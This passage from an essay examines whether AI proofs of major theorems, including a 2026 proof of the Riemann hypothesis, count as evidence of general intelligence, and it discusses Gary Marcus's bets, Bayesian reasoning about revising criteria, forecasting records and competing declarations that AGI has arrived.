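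It is harder to deny that a proof is correct now that anyone can run it through Lean, and mathematicians have argued about originality in detail. Critics more often object that the results are useless. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) concedes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI released in October. But he thinks that anyone who harps on this doesn't understand how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas could do new things with them, some of practical value.

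Aaronson is probably right, but his point hardly matters for AGI. Nobody judges Euclid's intelligence by how useful his proof of the infinitude of primes was. Usefulness matters only if AGI is defined in economic terms, as it is in OpenAI's charter.

Two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Marcus gave several reasons for caution, some better than others. He wrote that the result might not be very useful or technically innovative, that a 250,000-page proof was hardly elegant, and that Anthropic's share price had barely moved. He also compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory. We can learn very little about how general Claude is from the page count, which Alpöge later called a joke, or from the share price. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, since Claude can do many things besides mathematics.

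Marcus's point about resources is much better. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds of people or more had spent years building, and medicine and business have nothing like them. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. If so, he didn't invent this reason in November 2026 to explain away the proof.

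Mathematicians have not downgraded the Riemann hypothesis. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still described it as "the most classical and compelling" of the institute's seven challenges. People disagree over what solving it shows about the solver.

### When a revision is sound

Suppose someone thinks a system has a 20% chance of being general, and that a general system would have an 80% chance of solving a certain problem. How they should revise the 20% after the system tries the problem depends on how often a narrow system would solve it.

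| Chance that a narrow system solves the problem | Chance that the system is general, if it succeeds | Chance that the system is general, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% |
| 40% | 33% | 8% |

Success raises the odds from 1:4 to 20:1 in the first row, but only to 1:2 in the second. Revising the criterion means moving from the first row to the second. This is sound if people have learned something new about how narrow systems can succeed. For example, someone might learn that a developer can have a model practice on hundreds of millions of graded proofs. Or, as with Deep Blue, someone might try the successful system on other tasks and find that it can't do them.

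Changing the criterion is suspect if success is the only reason for it, though even then it isn't entirely wrong. Suppose someone thinks the two rows are equally likely to be correct. If the system succeeds, the chance that the second row is correct rises from 50% to 74%, because success was more likely in that row. Success alone should therefore make this person trust the test less.

But the chance that the system is general also rises, from 20% to 49%. As long as a general system was more likely to succeed than a narrow one, success is some evidence that the system is general. After a proof, a skeptic may reasonably say that the test was weaker than it had seemed, but needs further evidence against the machine to keep exactly the same opinion of it.

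A machine's failure at a task is evidence against its generality only if success would have been evidence for it. Anyone who once argued that machines weren't general because they couldn't prove new theorems therefore can't now dismiss such proofs as irrelevant without also withdrawing that argument.

### Asking for the evidence in advance

It is best to ask people what evidence they would accept before that evidence exists, but a definite answer can be hard to get. Around the end of 2025, two people argued online about FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI. One thought high scores would be decent evidence that AI would soon do original research, because research mathematicians had designed the hardest problems to resemble their own work. The other was skeptical, and the first asked what the skeptic would "EVER accept" as evidence that such research was coming.

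The skeptic answered that models with high scores on IQ tests and other exams still could not do what people with those scores can do. The skeptic added that it would be far more interesting to see an AI behave like "a playful, curious toddler" or a cat. The questioner objected that this reasoning could be used to dismiss any evidence, because one can always say that two abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines. The questioner said that nobody could then see progress coming until it had arrived.

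The skeptic had a good answer to part of this, which was that the question had changed. The argument was originally about evidence that AGI was near, and the skeptic's criterion was that AI independently produce new, correct ideas in science, medicine, philosophy and other fields. The list didn't mention mathematics, and the skeptic had never said that mathematical research would matter. The questioner didn't think mathematical research settled whether AGI was near either, and considered it coherent to expect real mathematical insight from AI soon and AGI only after more than 20 years.

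So a few months later the skeptic could say, without contradiction, that the unit distance proof didn't meet the criterion. But the skeptic had also argued from the fact that no language model had produced a notable new idea "in any academic or technical field". That was no longer true by May 2026. If the lack of new ideas was evidence against the models, a new idea from one of them should have changed the skeptic's view at least a little.

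Other people did commit to a criterion in advance. *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* is a prediction market on whether AI will be able to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medalists can solve. Its creator believed until recently that only an AGI could do this. The creator also admitted that, until 2022, they had been sure that common sense and explaining jokes required AGI, and wrote that superhuman mathematics without AGI would be "another big update". In October 2025 the market probability was 19%.

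Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* gave the reason that matters most for the calculation above: developers can supervise mathematics automatically. People who made such arguments before the Riemann proof can reasonably treat it as fairly weak evidence of AGI. They too may have been reacting to successes, since Hilton wrote after the olympiad gold medals, but others can test their explanation by using it to predict results in other fields.

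### Marcus's tasks and bets

A bet makes it harder to revise a criterion quietly, because it comes with a deadline and somebody has to pay. Marcus has offered several. In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely exist by 2029, and Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, report that others increased the pool to $500,000 and that Musk did not respond. Marcus and Davis had chosen five tasks:

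- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a program can check

They wrote that an AGI "would have to clear at least three" of the five. This makes clearing three a necessary condition for AGI, but a bet has to treat it as sufficient, or nobody could win by pointing to a machine that had done it. If a machine clears three and Marcus still denies that it is an AGI, critics can cite the bet to accuse him of moving the goalposts, and he can reply that the original wording only set a minimum.

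When Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet against that too. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered within moments to raise the stake to $10 million.

In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet with Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* they list ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds of 10 to 1, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take the bet for the money alone. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result affects only the choice of charity.

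The new list drops the cooking task, because neither man wanted the outcome to depend on robots, and keeps the other four. It adds writing biographies and legal briefs, learning almost any new video game within hours, and producing Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy discoveries. The pass mark rose from three out of five to eight out of ten, and almost no human can do some of the new tasks. One reader commented under the post that the prize-winning work would show substantially more than AGI.

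The 2024 test is harder than the one from 2022. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. They gave a 96% chance that by 2030 AI would do more than two of the tasks Marcus had proposed, enough to meet the 2022 threshold. But Marcus made the change openly, three years before the deadline, and his opponent accepted it. The two men also chose their words more carefully this time, agreeing that eight out of ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality, so neither has to concede that AGI exists if Brundage wins.

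### What "arbitrary" proofs requires

For the mathematical task in the bet, a machine has to start from "arbitrary proofs" that mathematicians have published in ordinary language and produce versions that a program can check. This is called autoformalization. In 2026, AI systems did it for the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, which are far longer than a typical paper, so difficulty is probably no longer the obstacle.

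But the developers chose those theorems, and "arbitrary" means that someone else chooses them. After Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage added a footnote with a definite test. The judges pick 20 papers from different areas, and the machine has to succeed on all 20. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the machine can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages.

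The restriction makes each paper easier, but the test as a whole is hard because it requires a perfect score. If failures are independent, a system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of getting all 20, and one that succeeds on 99% has an 82% chance. An even chance requires a success rate of about 96.6%, which a handful of famous successes can't establish.

The judges will also have to decide what counts as converting a proof. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, doesn't correspond to its written proof. The bet requires a formal version of the published argument, so a system that ignored the paper and found its own proof would arguably fail. The suggested limit for each task is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that AI would manage this task before 2030, an estimate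 that now looks low, if anything.

Even so, success in mathematics wouldn't be enough for Brundage to win the bet. If AI manages all six of the tasks meant for ordinary adults and experts, and the proofs as well, it will have completed seven. The eighth has to be a great book, a great screenplay or a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery. Brundage could try to count a proof as the discovery, but the judges would have to accept mathematics as science, and the bet requires "little or no human involvement" in the discovery, which would exclude the Riemann proof.

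Winning a bet doesn't necessarily persuade anyone. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettor expected nothing else fundamental to remain once machines could beat humans at mathematics. His opponent, Michael Vassar, asked by email how winning such a bet could change people's minds. The gold-medal scores of July 2025 look like a win for the bettor, but people can still disagree about what a gold medal means.

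### Forecasts of mathematical results

Several people and sites have made numerical forecasts about mathematical results. These forecasts give some idea of how well people can judge in advance what is hard for a machine.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued with Yudkowsky in November 2021 about how soon AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gives his estimates in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and in a comment on *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*. Forecasters on Metaculus answered *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, and *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, by isinlor (2020). Traders answered a similar question, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* Litt's forecast comes from a bet with a colleague, which New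 Scientist (2026) describes.

| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | AI wins olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Under 8% | It did, in July 2025 |
| November 2021 | AI solves the hardest olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | Neither gold-medal system solved the sixth problem in 2025, usually the hardest |
| November 2024 | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | It didn't |
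| March 2025 | AI writes a paper as good as the best by humans by 2030 | 25% | By March 2026 Litt expected to lose |
| July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% | It did, in September 2026 |
| November 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% | It did |
| November 2026 | Date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 2035 | 20 November 2026 |

AI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem in September, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported at the time. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, put the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026 at 10%, but the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

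One surprise doesn't make a probability wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but nearly all the surprises here were in the same direction. The forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was the least accurate. Mowshowitz points out that the forecast date was in the 2040s as recently as July, so forecasters were moving in the right direction but much too slowly. He adds that many of them don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

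Claude did no better. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later described its biggest mistake as failing to treat the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask when something has already happened. After the proof, one market's probability that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

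Experts disagreed just as widely in their descriptions of the models. The newsletter post *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, written when GPT-5.2 came out, called the fall of mathematics "just a matter of time", though it allowed that AI progress might stall. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, said that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That view may have been defensible for the models available in August, but it was a poor guide to the next three months.

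People probably judged the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis largely by how long humans had failed to prove it. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt argues that the time humans need is not a good measure of difficulty. The best students have about an hour and a half for an olympiad problem, but a professional mathematician might well take longer. Contest problems need only a limited set of techniques, while researchers try everything. Litt also told Nature that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math", and he was puzzled at the time that models with superhuman knowledge weren't already making big discoveries.

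Judging a task by how hard it is for people can overstate or understate how hard it is for AI. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that only a few years ago people mocked leading models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently, as a pocket calculator can. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the olympiad at which two of the best systems failed on a problem for school students.

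This is a problem for everyone who uses the theorem test, because how much a proof reveals depends on how likely a narrow system was to find it. If forecasters couldn't tell whether any system would prove the hypothesis within nine years, they also couldn't estimate how often a narrow one would. So nobody should have been very confident of the 1% in the invented example, or be very confident of the 40% now. Experiments on what the same models can do on other tasks are a better guide than anyone's sense of how hard the theorem was.

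### Who says that AGI has arrived

Both skeptics and people who declare that AGI has arrived change the criterion. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but in September 2026 the company announced "the AGI era" on the strength of its ARC-AGI-3 score, a change of criterion that made the declaration easier. Bender and Hanna (2023), two critics of the AI industry, made a similar complaint about Blaise Agüera y Arcas's 2023 declaration that AGI was "already here". In their podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, they called his claim a maze of hype and moving goalposts.

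| Who | When | Position | Stated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | 2023 | AGI is here | Models can do things nobody directly trained them to do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-5 is 57% of the way | Ten mental abilities at the level of a well-educated adult |
| Huang and Brockman | September 2026 | AGI is here | None |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | "The AGI era" has begun | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, on the adapted setup |
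| ARC Prize | September 2026 | Declines to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI | A full score on the standard setup is necessary but not sufficient |
| Hassabis | 2026 | Expects AGI within three years | Every human cognitive ability; also the Einstein test |
| Marcus | November 2026 | AGI has not arrived | An AGI would not have needed Alpöge's guidance |

Some executives have preferred terms that don't mean the same as AGI. In August 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that we are already in "the Singularity", a term that usually means a period of runaway technological change. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) notes that Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg followed with long posts about "superhuman AI".

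Nobody in the table declared that AGI had arrived because a machine had proved a theorem. Agüera y Arcas's declaration came almost three years before the unit distance proof, and the September 2026 declarations came two months before the Riemann proof. Only Marcus cites the Riemann proof, to explain why it isn't enough. Under his criterion, if a later model proves an equally important theorem from a single prompt, he will have to find another reason or change his verdict. Huang and Brockman gave no criterion, so no result could show that they were wrong.
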